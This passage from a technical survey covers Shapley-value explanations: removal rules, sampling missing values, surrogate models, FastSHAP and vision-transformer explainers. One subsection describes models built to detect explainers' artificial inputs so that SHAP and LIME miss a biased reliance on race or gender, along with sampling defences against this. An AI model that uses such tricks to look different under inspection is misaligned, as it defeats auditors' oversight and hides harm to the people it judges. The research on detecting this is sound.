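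*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) starts from a different complaint about conditional removal. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlation $\rho$ between the features. The conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

$$x_1 + \frac{x_1x_2}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 - x_2^2 - 1\right)$$

The scores add up correctly, but they contain squares that are not in the model. A conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, the closest approximation to the model that uses only the known features. The paper favours oblique projections, which project onto the same set of functions at an angle that accounts for the dependence between features, and finds that their scores are more faithful to the formula. That is an advantage if the reader wants the formula explained, but it would not persuade Frye and colleagues, who regard the formula as partly arbitrary.

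**Causal Shapley values** use knowledge of how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines $v(S)$ as the expected output after an intervention on the real features in $S$, including the intervention's effects on other features. Janzing and colleagues use the same formula, $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but intervene only on the program's input fields, so their version reduces to marginal removal.

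Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with bicycle rentals. The season affects the temperature, which affects rentals, and the model's only input is the temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 10 more rentals per degree, and that the temperature averages 3 degrees in winter, 10 in spring, 20 in summer and 15 in autumn. The yearly average is 12 degrees, so the prediction for a 13-degree day is 10 rentals above average in any season. The methods divide those 10 rentals as follows.

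| Method | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Causal | −45 | 55 | 15 | −5 |
| Causal, causes always added before effects | −90 | 100 | 30 | −20 |

Marginal removal gives the same explanation for both days. The causal values reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The last row uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The season therefore gets full credit for its influence on temperature.

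In this example, conditional removal would give the same numbers as the causal row. The two methods give different results when the model uses only the season, as it might when predicting hotel occupancy. Conditional removal then gives some credit to temperature because observing a warm day makes summer more likely, while causal removal gives it none because warming the day wouldn't change the season.

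Heskes and colleagues describe four causal structures that all produce the same distribution of features, so the user can't tell from the data which one applies and has to specify it. A partial causal order is often enough, such as placing age and sex before income and savings, but the user must also say whether features within a group influence one another or share a hidden cause. A wrong order leads to wrong scores, and the user can't detect the mistake from the output.

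Asymmetric values are especially sensitive to the stated order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent, equally likely binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of a quarter. Declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the asymmetric credits to 0 for the first and a half for the second, even though neither input influences the other.

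### Models built to mislead an explanation

A model's odd behaviour on splices can be deliberate as well as an accident of training. Its owner can build a system that recognises unnatural inputs and treats them differently from real ones. Marginal removal relies heavily on unnatural inputs, so its scores then reflect behaviour that customers never encounter. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that such a system could deceive SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input being explained.

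More realistic filler is the obvious defence, since the deception fails if the model can't distinguish the explainer's inputs from real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tested this defence with three generators of artificial data. Their biased models used only a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, on real inputs. They counted the deception as successful if the explanation didn't rank that feature first, and they allowed the deceptive models to train with the same generators.

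Two of the three generators, one based on random forests and one on a network of Gaussian units, made LIME considerably harder to deceive on records of criminal defendants and on German credit applications. The third, an autoencoder, made LIME easier to deceive, probably because its settings were poorly chosen. On data about crime in US communities, even the two better generators helped little. Many features in that data are population shares that must add up to 1, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators did not capture these constraints while the deceptive model learned them.

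SHAP gained less than LIME. The modified SHAP still combined generated values with the applicant's own, so it could produce unrealistic records when the generated record wasn't close enough to the real one. The experiment therefore tested more realistic background data rather than full conditional removal, which might do better with a good enough estimate of the distribution. That estimate is the weak point, because the defence works only if the explainer's generator is better than the owner's detector, and the owner usually has more data. For this reason, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

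ManifoldShap performed well against the same kind of deception on the defendant and crime data. It ranked race first for most cases and never ranked a decoy feature first. However, the explainer used the same region $Z$ that determined where the model switched behaviour. An inspector wouldn't know that boundary, so the result shows what the method can do in the best case.

None of this matters much to a developer debugging their own model. But when the person being audited supplies the model, a marginal explanation that shows no problems is weak evidence that the model has none.

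### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that no removal rule is better in general and that each is "the right answer to a different question". Watson recommends marginal removal for finding out what a model has learned, and conditional removal for checking a model's performance when it would be unfair to penalise it for inputs far from its training data. Watson considers causal removal necessary for discovery and for advice on how to change an outcome.

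Marginal removal is the natural choice for debugging, because conditional removal can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. However, marginal scores may reflect the model's behaviour on impossible inputs. A sensible check is to recompute the scores without implausible spliced inputs, as ManifoldShap does, and to look more closely at any feature whose score changes a lot.

Watson disagrees with Chen and colleagues about recourse, which is advice on how a person could get a better decision. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for rejected loan applicants, because the goal is to learn what the lender's model responds to. Watson cites a proof that recommendations that ignore causes are guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect other features.

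In the salary model from earlier in the report, raising the experience field from 3 to 13 years adds 10 to the prediction. But a 25-year-old who gains ten years of experience will also be 35, and the age term adds another 4. Marginal removal accurately describes the effect of editing the experience field alone, but applicants can't gain experience without getting older, so Watson has the better argument. If nobody can defend a causal order for the features, it is safer to write out a complete, realistic future record and run the model on it.

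In a **proxy audit**, marginal removal can't detect a protected attribute that isn't a model input, and if the attribute is an input, it misses any influence the attribute has through other features. Watson modelled the risk scores of criminal defendants in Florida and found that race received more credit under causal removal than under marginal removal, because the assumed causal order allowed race to affect features such as the number of prior offences. Conditional removal is more practical than causal removal for a first search because it doesn't need a causal order.

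In **scientific discovery**, the model is a tool for learning about the world, so the main reason for marginal removal no longer applies. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* recommends the conditional version for finding which features carry information about the prediction. It also provides confidence intervals, which help determine whether a feature's importance differs from zero. In a simulation with five independent, normally distributed features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, though this is about the easiest case for such a method.

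The choice of removal rule can change which features look worth studying. In Watson's analysis of the diabetes data, total cholesterol got a large score under marginal removal and almost none under conditional or causal removal, because it overlaps so much with the other cholesterol measurements. Researchers who know part of the causal order can use it, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) does for gene data by using asymmetric conditional values. It notes that the causal order would make no difference under marginal removal, because marginal removal breaks the links between features.

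| Purpose | Removal rule | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Marginal | A feature that the function ignores gets zero, so the scores point to fields the program reads | Scores may reflect outputs on impossible inputs |
| Recourse | Causal, if someone can defend the causal order; otherwise run the model on complete, realistic changed records | Changing one feature in real life often changes others | A wrong causal order produces advice that doesn't work |
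| Proxy audit | Conditional, with the protected attribute on the feature list, followed by tests that change suspected proxies | It can detect information about an attribute that the model never receives | An auditor may mistake correlation for use of a proxy |
| Scientific discovery | Conditional for a first screening; causal or asymmetric where the causal order is known | Informative features get credit even if the model dropped them in favour of a correlated one | Features with no causal role can rank high |

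## Sampling missing values in tables

Conditional removal requires the average output $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ for every coalition, and for most models no simple formula gives it. Monte Carlo estimation approximates this average with random draws. It takes four steps for each coalition:

1. Estimate how the missing features vary given the kept ones.
2. Draw $K$ sets of missing values from that estimate.
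3. Join each set to the kept values and run the model on the $K$ completed records.
4. Average the outputs.

$$\hat{v}(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, x_{\text{rest}}^{(k)}\big)$$

The Shapley formula then turns these averages into scores. Infillers for tables, also called samplers, differ in how they do the first two steps.

### A linear example in which the ranking reverses

Take the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The output is 5 for the input (1, 2) and 0 on average.

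If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, $x_2$ is normal with mean 0.8 and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Five draws of $x_2$ might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9. The outputs are 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.9, which average 3.9. With more draws, the average approaches 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. If only $x_2 = 2$ is known, $x_1$ has mean 1.6, and the average output is 3 × 1.6 + 2 = 6.8.

| Known features | $v(S)$, conditional removal | $v(S)$, marginal removal |
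|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 3.8 | 3 |
| $x_2$ only | 6.8 | 2 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

Under conditional removal, $x_1$ adds 3.8 when it comes first and −1.8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. $x_2$ adds 6.8 when it comes first and 1.2 when it comes second, so its value is 4. The marginal Shapley values are 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which reverses their ranking.

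The first feature has the larger coefficient, but $x_2 = 2$ is the more unusual value, and knowing it raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 1.6. The actual value of $x_1$ is only 1, so learning it then reduces the expected output. Even a fairly weak correlation can reverse the ranking. Both conditional values are 2.5 at a correlation of 0.2, and $x_2$ ranks first above that.

Real data can produce equally sharp disagreements. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank balances and transactions. They added up the scores within 12 groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under marginal removal. They trust the conditional version more because it was more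 accurate on simulated data. But the true conditional values for these customers are unknown, and the linear example shows that the two rules can disagree even when both are calculated exactly.

Random error from the draws is fairly easy to control. With 250 draws per coalition in the linear example, each conditional Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.06, far less than the gap between 1 and 4. Olsen, Glad and colleagues also used 250 draws in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) and found that more draws improved accuracy only marginally.

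More draws don't correct the error if they come from the wrong distribution. The total doesn't reveal the error either, because the sampler affects neither the prediction nor the average output. The two scores add up to 5 even if the sampler is badly wrong.

A linear model doesn't need sampling, since running it once on the average input is enough. Chen and colleagues used this shortcut in a 2020 paper. The slowest part of their calculation doesn't depend on the person whose prediction is being explained, so they could do it once and reuse the result for everyone.

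### Borrowing values from similar rows

Real data rarely come with a known distribution. The most direct substitute is to borrow the missing values from people who resemble the person being explained. Aas and colleagues give every training row $i$ a weight based on its distance from that person, measured only on the kept features:

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x_S^{i})^{T}\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(x_S - x_S^{i})}{|S|}}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

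Here $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the kept features, which puts them on a common scale and accounts for their correlations. The method keeps the highest-weighted rows that together make up, say, 90% of the total weight. It fills in the person's missing features with the values from each of these rows in turn, runs the model each time, and takes a weighted average of the outputs.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how similar a row must be to get much weight. In the linear example with $x_1 = 1$ known and $\sigma = 0.1$, a row with $x_1 = 1.1$ gets a weight of 0.61 and a row with $x_1 = 1.3$ only 0.01. A bandwidth this narrow leaves few useful rows, so the average becomes noisy. A wide bandwidth gives more weight to people who aren't similar, which weakens the link between the features. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and unlimited data, a weighted average over all rows gives Shapley values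 of 1.4 and 3.6, which lie between the correct values of 1 and 4 and the marginal values of 3 and 2. As $\sigma$ grows further, the method approaches marginal removal.

Aas and colleagues tried a fixed bandwidth of 0.1 and a statistical criterion that selects the bandwidth from the data. Applying the criterion separately to each coalition and person took so long that they recommend a version that uses one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size.

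Close matches become scarce as the coalition grows, whatever the bandwidth. In their experiments, the method did very well when only a few features were known, but assuming a normal distribution worked better for larger coalitions. So they combined the two, using weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and a normal distribution for larger ones. They chose this cut-off ad hoc, so it may not suit other data.

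### Assuming a shape for the distribution

The Gaussian sampler assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. It needs only their means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which it estimates from the training data. The missing features given the kept ones are then also normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

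$$\Sigma_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S,\text{rest}}$$

$\Sigma_{\text{rest},S}$ contains the covariances between missing and kept features. The first formula shifts the expected missing values according to how far the kept values are from their means. The second subtracts the part of the variance that the kept features explain. In the linear example, the formulas give the mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.36.

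The Gaussian assumption can work tolerably even when it is false. The salary data from earlier in the report contain only three kinds of people, so they are far from normally distributed. For a 25-year-old, the Gaussian sampler would draw about 3.5 years of experience, give or take 0.7. The resulting $v(S)$ is about 23.5, close to the correct 23 and far from the 40 that marginal sampling gives.

The Gaussian sampler fails when a straight line and a constant spread describe the data badly. If a feature clusters around two separate values, the sampler may generate values between them, where no real data lie. It can also generate negative amounts for a quantity that is always positive. More training data don't correct the shape of the distribution it assumes. On skewed, strictly positive simulated data, Olsen and colleagues found that the sampler was no more accurate with 5,000 rows than with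 1,000.

The Gaussian copula sampler relaxes part of the assumption. A copula describes how features depend on one another separately from how each is distributed on its own. Aas and colleagues use it in three steps:

1. Replace each value by its rank among the observed values of that feature, then by the point with the same rank in a standard normal distribution. An income at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
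2. Draw the missing features on this new scale with the Gaussian formulas.
3. Convert the draws back. If the draw for savings is −0.5, which is the 31st percentile of a normal distribution, the proposed value is the 31st percentile of observed savings.

This preserves skewed and bounded distributions, and the sampler never draws savings outside the observed range. But the copula still assumes that features depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution. Suppose $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2 = x_1^2$. Then $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly, but their correlation on the new scale is zero, so the copula draws them independently, which amounts to marginal removal.

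In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) added two samplers of this type. One assumes the data follow a Burr distribution, which allows only positive values, and the other assumes a generalised hyperbolic distribution, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed. When Olsen and Christensen changed their simulated data from normal to Burr, the samplers that assume a particular distribution became notably less accurate.

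### Sorting similar rows with trees

Conditional inference trees don't assume a distribution. In *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) fit one tree for each coalition, with the kept features as inputs and all the missing features together as the outcome. Each split uses significance tests to choose a kept feature and a second criterion to choose the split point. When splitting stops, each training row belongs to one leaf, or final group, of the tree.

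To explain the model's prediction for a person, the sampler finds the leaf that matches their kept values and draws the missing values from training rows in that leaf. Each draw takes all the missing values from one row, which preserves the links among those features. If the leaf has only 20 rows, 250 draws will contain many repeats, so the sampler runs the model once for each distinct row and weights each output by how often it drew that row.

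The tree treats everyone in a leaf as interchangeable. If 25-year-olds and 40-year-olds share a leaf in the salary data, the sampler can give a 25-year-old 18 years of experience. With little data, the tests may find no significant split. The whole dataset then forms one leaf, and the method becomes marginal removal without warning the user.

### Learning every coalition with one autoencoder

Fitting a separate tree for each coalition becomes impractical as features are added. A variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC) handles every coalition with a single generative model. An autoencoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and then reconstructs the record from that code. A variational autoencoder produces a distribution over codes, so one record can have several plausible codes.

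Frye and colleagues use three neural networks for their version:

- The encoder, $q(z \mid x)$, takes a complete record $x$ and gives a distribution over codes $z$.
- The masked encoder, $r(z \mid x_S)$, does the same with only the kept features.
- The decoder, $p(x \mid z)$, turns a code into a distribution over feature values.

After training, the sampler draws a code from the masked encoder and then draws feature values from the decoder. Each new code gives another plausible completion. Together, the two networks define the estimated distribution

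$$\hat{p}(x \mid x_S) = \int p(x \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz$$

Training should make real records likely under this distribution, but the integral over all codes is too hard to compute. The encoder provides a way round this. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z \mid x)$ turns the integral into an average over the encoder's codes, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound that training can maximise instead:

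$$\log \hat{p}(x \mid x_S) \;\geq\; E_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\big)$$

The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the record. The second penalises any gap between the codes from the complete record and those from the kept features alone. Each training step takes a complete record, hides a random set of features, and adjusts the networks to raise the bound. The encoder is used only in training, because its input includes the missing values, which are unknown during sampling.

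Frye and colleagues add another penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$, which keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, such as a standard normal. Only this penalty makes the codes vary smoothly from one record to the next. The team chose the code length by testing on held-out data. Two numbers were enough for the closely correlated abalone measurements, while the census data needed eight.

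The version by Olsen and colleagues also passes the kept values to the decoder, which generates only the missing ones. It can learn from training rows with gaps because it always treats the gaps as hidden and leaves them out of the reconstruction score. Their network had 18,724 parameters, yet it worked well with as few as 100 training rows. They point out that each row provides many training examples, since its $M$ features can be hidden in $2^M$ ways.

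A single network won't be equally accurate for every coalition. By default, training hides each feature with probability one half. With 100 features, that nearly always leaves about 50 known, but the Shapley calculation also uses much smaller and larger coalitions. Olsen and colleagues changed the training to hide features in the combinations the explanation would use. With 100 features and 10,000 training rows, this halved the average error in the Shapley values, from 0.101 to 0.050.

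Users cannot easily detect such weak spots. In their survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues warn that it is difficult to check a generative model's accuracy across an exponential number of conditional distributions. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different samplers.

### Newer generative models

Adversarial random forests are a more recent alternative. The method trains a random forest to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, generates better artificial rows from the forest's leaves, and repeats until the forest can no longer distinguish the two. *Adversarial random forests for density estimation and generative modeling* (2022) introduces the method for tables that mix numbers and categories, and reports that it runs on a standard laptop. The method also aims to reduce the large amounts of data and tuning that deep generative models often need.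 *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) applies it to conditional feature importance, which measures what a feature adds once the others are known.

Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and normalising flows, which transform simple random numbers through reversible steps, could in principle also sample missing values. They would need to draw those values given any set of kept ones, not just generate complete rows. Olsen and Christensen's 2026 comparison doesn't show whether either would do better, because its only generative samplers are conditional inference trees and VAEAC.

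### Categories, coalitions and reuse

Many tables contain categorical features such as occupation or marital status. Samplers that use the distance formula or the normal distribution can't handle these directly because both need numbers. One workaround is one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with a yes/no column for each category. If one of eight features has ten categories, the table grows from 8 columns to 17. If each column then counts as a feature, the number of coalitions grows from 256 to 131,072. A Gaussian sampler may also produce 0.4 for a column that can only be 0 or 1.

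Trees can split on categories directly. VAEAC one-hot encodes them inside the network, but its decoder gives a probability for each category and draws one, so the explanation still has one score per original feature.

| Sampler | Handles categories directly | What the user has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rows | No | A covariance matrix and one or more bandwidths |
| Gaussian | No | One mean vector and one covariance matrix |
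| Gaussian copula | No | Each feature's distribution and one covariance matrix |
| Conditional inference trees | Yes | One tree per coalition |
| VAEAC | Yes | One set of networks for all coalitions |

After the sampler is fitted, it must be used to generate draws for all $2^M$ coalitions except the empty and full ones. In their 2023 comparison, Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions of a model with eight features, which has 254 such coalitions. They used 250 draws for each prediction and coalition, so this took 250 × 250 × 254 = 15,875,000 model runs. The mortgage model's 28 features would give more than 268 million coalitions for every customer.

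For larger tables, explainers therefore work with a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP, the method that Aas and colleagues extended, treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a weighted regression. It looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average output. The weights are very uneven. With ten features, a coalition of one feature counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Drawing coalitions in proportion to these weights concentrates the work where it matters most. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the method always includes them.

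A sampler describes only the data, so the same one works for every model that uses those features, whereas a surrogate must be trained again for each model. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers could fit a good generative model to a popular dataset once and share it. An auditor comparing two lending models could also run both on the same completed records, so that any difference in the scores would come from the models, not the sampled values.

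*shapr* (2025) describes an R package, with a Python wrapper, that offers a wide range of methods for estimating conditional $v(S)$. It identifies only one other library that deals with conditional Shapley values at all, shapiq, which uses a simple tree-based regression.

### Why Tree SHAP's path-dependent option falls short

Tree SHAP's option for users without background data appears to avoid sampling. It follows the branch that matches the person when a split uses a known feature. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training examples.

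These shares reflect only the splits higher up the tree, so whether the method accounts for a correlation depends on the order of the splits. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 90% of cases, and a tree splits on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the method follows that branch and uses the correct conditional weights for $x_2$, since 90% of the training examples there have $x_2 = 1$. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, it gives each branch of the split on $x_1$ its marginal weight of one half, although $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of such cases.

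This fits Frye and colleagues' check on the drug-use survey, where Tree SHAP roughly matched the marginal scores. Their random forest predicted LSD use from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. Tree SHAP scored the most predictive feature higher than marginal removal did, and the others somewhat lower. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on predictive features first, and that Tree SHAP favours features used in early splits.

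Aas and colleagues reached a similar result with simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional values. With ten skewed features, Tree SHAP's average error was 1.181, compared with 1.182 for marginal removal. Their combination of weighted rows and a normal distribution reduced the error to 0.199. When the features were normally distributed and strongly correlated, Tree SHAP did worse than marginal removal. In their survey, Chen and colleagues still class the path-dependent option as conditional, but mark it as biased. Someone who needs conditional values for a tree model should therefore use a sampler or a surrogate, as they would for any other model.

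## Training a surrogate to predict from partial inputs

A surrogate predicts the explained model's output from the kept features alone, so it estimates $v(S)$ without filling in values for the removed ones. Frye and colleagues proposed this approach as an alternative to their autoencoder. Among the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues catalogued, L2X and REAL-X also train surrogates, but to select a small set of influential features rather than to score every feature.

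### Why fitting the output gives conditional removal

Let $g$ be any function of the kept features, and let $v(S)$ be the conditional version, calculated from each record's own kept values. The gap between the model's output and $g$ has two parts:

$$f(X) - g(X_S) = \big[f(X) - v(S)\big] + \big[v(S) - g(X_S)\big]$$

Now square both sides and average over records that share the same kept values. The second bracket is constant across those records. The first averages to zero, because $v(S)$ is their mean output. The product of the two brackets therefore drops out, which leaves

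$$E\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_S)\big] + E\big[(g(X_S) - v(S))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right measures how much the output varies among records with the same kept values, and it does not depend on $g$. The second term is the error of $g$ as an estimate of $v(S)$. Training that reduces the total must therefore reduce this error, without requiring anyone to calculate $v(S)$ or sample missing values.

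The linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, whose features have a correlation of 0.8, illustrates the split. If only $x_1$ is known, $v(S)$ is $3.8x_1$ and the unavoidable variance is 0.36. A surrogate that predicts the marginal answer, $3x_1$, has an average squared gap of 1, the sum of the 0.36 and an error of 0.64. Predicting $3.8x_1$ instead removes the 0.64.

For a classifier that outputs class probabilities, the KL divergence can replace the squared gap. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove the corresponding identity:

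$$E\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(X)\,\|\,g(x_S)) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(v(S)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The divergence depends on the surrogate only through the sum $-\sum_k f_k \log g_k$. Averaging this sum over records replaces each probability $f_k$ with its mean, which is $v(S)$ for class $k$. If two completions of a patient's record are equally likely, and the model gives them disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the best surrogate predicts 0.7. Swapping the arguments and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)$ would give 0.75.

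Explanations in log-odds need similar care. The log-odds of the average probability, 0.7, is 0.85, but the average of the two completions' log-odds is 1.10. A surrogate trained on probabilities gives 0.85.

### The training procedure

Take the salary model from earlier in the report. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a record and run the explained model on it. For the 25-year-old with 3 years of experience, the output is 23.
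2. Draw a coalition, such as age alone.
3. Replace the other features with a mask value. With zero as the mask value, the record becomes age 25, experience 0.
4. Add an indicator for each feature, 0 if it is kept and 1 if it is removed. The surrogate's input is now (25, 0, 0, 1).
5. Run the surrogate and adjust its parameters to bring its prediction closer to 23.

When the coalition is empty, every record becomes the same input, (0, 0, 1, 1). The targets for that input are 23, 44 and 71 in equal numbers, so the best prediction is their mean, 46. When the surrogate receives only an age of 25, the target is always 23, so the best prediction is 23. Both predictions are the values that conditional removal requires.

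The surrogate is trained to predict the model's output, not the salary in the data. A surrogate fitted to real salaries would estimate what people with the kept features earn. If the 25-year-olds in the data earn 30, it would predict 30 and hide the model's mistake. The two targets lead to the same surrogate if the model's outputs are exactly the right averages or probabilities, but we shouldn't assume that when explaining a model. Fitting to outputs also removes the need for labeled training records.

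In theory, the distribution of coalitions in step 2 doesn't matter as long as every coalition has some chance of appearing, because the best prediction for one coalition doesn't depend on how often the others appear. In practice, a surrogate has limited capacity and training time, so it fits common coalitions best. As with VAEAC, hiding each feature with probability one half would rarely produce very small or very large coalitions, so the surrogate would fit them poorly.

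Frye and colleagues draw coalitions using the weights in the Shapley formula, which give every coalition size the same total weight. Covert and colleagues draw the number of image patches to keep from a uniform distribution, then choose that many patches at random. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses Kernel SHAP's weights but leaves out the empty and full coalitions. The average output gives the value for the empty coalition and the prediction itself gives the value for the full one, so neither requires a surrogate.

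The mask value must be distinguishable from real data. Frye and colleagues used −1, which never occurred in their data. Zero also works if the indicators distinguish a missing value from a real zero. Either number would be a crude filler in the explained model, but only the surrogate receives it, and the surrogate learns during training to treat it as unknown. Covert and colleagues hid image patches either by setting them to zero or by blocking them inside the network, and both methods worked about equally well after training on incomplete images.

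### One shared surrogate or one regression per coalition

The alternative to a shared surrogate is to fit a separate regression for each coalition, with only the kept features as inputs and the explained model's output as the target. This differs from retraining the explained model without some features, because the regressions still predict that model's outputs.

A separate regression for each coalition has a single task and needs no masks. Olsen and Christensen note that separate regressions were quite consistently the most accurate option in an earlier comparison. But this approach requires 254 models for 8 features and 16,382 for 14, and an image has far too many coalitions for it to be practical. A shared surrogate needs only one model, but covering every coalition would take one masked copy of each record per coalition. For Olsen and Christensen's largest dataset, which has 14 features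 and 30,000 training records, that would be about 491 million rows, so training uses a sample of the masked copies.

The number of regressions also made the separate approach impractical for models that train slowly, such as deep networks. TabPFN avoids this problem because its developers have already trained it on more than 100 million synthetic tables. A user supplies rows with known outcomes and rows without them, and TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes in one pass without changing its parameters. Olsen and Christensen used the explained model's outputs as the known outcomes and tried four ways of handling coalitions.

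| Variant | Example rows given to TabPFN | How the removed features are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | The training rows, with only the kept columns | Their columns are absent |
| Direct | The complete training rows | Marked as missing in the new rows only |
| Augmented | Up to 50,000 masked rows covering all coalitions | Marked as missing in example and new rows |
| Augmented by size | Up to 50,000 masked rows for coalitions of one size | Marked as missing in example and new rows |

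The direct variant performed poorly. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the synthetic tables contained too few cases with whole columns missing. Masked example rows help, but the limit of 50,000 rows leaves about 197 per coalition when there are 8 features and only 3 when there are 14. Handling one coalition size at a time raises the figure for 8 features to at least 714. The separate variant was the most accurate of the four overall, and it needs no masked copies.

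### Learning the Shapley values themselves

A surrogate returns $v(S)$ in a single run, whereas a sampler needs many runs of the explained model. To reach the same precision, Frye and colleagues needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations with their surrogate as with their infiller. A Shapley calculation still requires $v(S)$ for many coalitions and must be repeated for every new prediction.

FastSHAP avoids this by training another network, called the explainer, to output all the Shapley values at once. It uses the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP solves that regression separately for each prediction, while FastSHAP trains one network $\phi(x)$ to solve it for all inputs by minimising

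$$E_x\,E_S\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

with coalitions drawn according to Kernel SHAP's weights. For each input, the exact Shapley values minimise the inner average among all scores that sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Training therefore doesn't need any Shapley values as examples.

FastSHAP can make its scores add up to the correct total by dividing any shortfall equally among them. If three scores sum to 4.4 and should sum to 5, each rises by 0.2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the overall distance from the true values. They also draw each coalition together with its complement, which makes training less noisy.

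Jethani and colleagues originally tested FastSHAP on four tables with 12 to 96 features. On three of them, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match a single run of FastSHAP's explainer, and the best competing method needed 200 to 500. The advantage was similar on the fourth table, where they also tried marginal removal and a fixed baseline, so FastSHAP doesn't depend on having a surrogate.

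These comparisons measure only the explainer's own error. Jethani and colleagues treated Kernel SHAP's converged results as the correct answer, and both methods used the same $v(S)$. Any error the surrogate made on a coalition was therefore also present in those results.

They also explained an image classifier on photographs from ten classes, scoring each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, compared with almost 10 hours for Kernel SHAP with a surrogate. Training took 146 minutes in total, about 73 more than training the surrogate alone, so FastSHAP took less time overall than Kernel SHAP after roughly 125 images. Hiding FastSHAP's top-ranked cells reduced the classifier's accuracy faster than hiding Kernel SHAP's, but Kernel SHAP was slightly better at finding cells that were enough for the classifier to get the right answer. FastSHAP didn't adjust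 the scores to add up to the prediction in this experiment, so they may not.

### Surrogates for vision transformers

Covert and colleagues applied the same design to vision transformers. Their models divided an image into 196 patches and combined information from them through a mechanism called attention. To remove a patch, they set the attention it receives to zero in every layer, so the prediction depends only on the remaining patches and nothing has to fill in for the removed one.

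Removing patches without further training wasn't enough, because the classifiers hadn't been trained on incomplete images. Most ways of removing patches worked well with less than a quarter of the image missing. Beyond that, the untuned classifiers' predictions moved increasingly far from those for the full image. Some change is unavoidable when information is removed, but the predictions of a copy fine-tuned with the KL loss stayed closer, and this copy served as the surrogate.

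The team then trained an explainer with FastSHAP's loss. It took about 19 hours for a set of photographs and 60 hours for a set of bone and joint X-rays, on a machine with two graphics cards. The resulting scores were about as accurate as Kernel SHAP after 120,000 model evaluations. Covert and colleagues also proved a limit on the average error:

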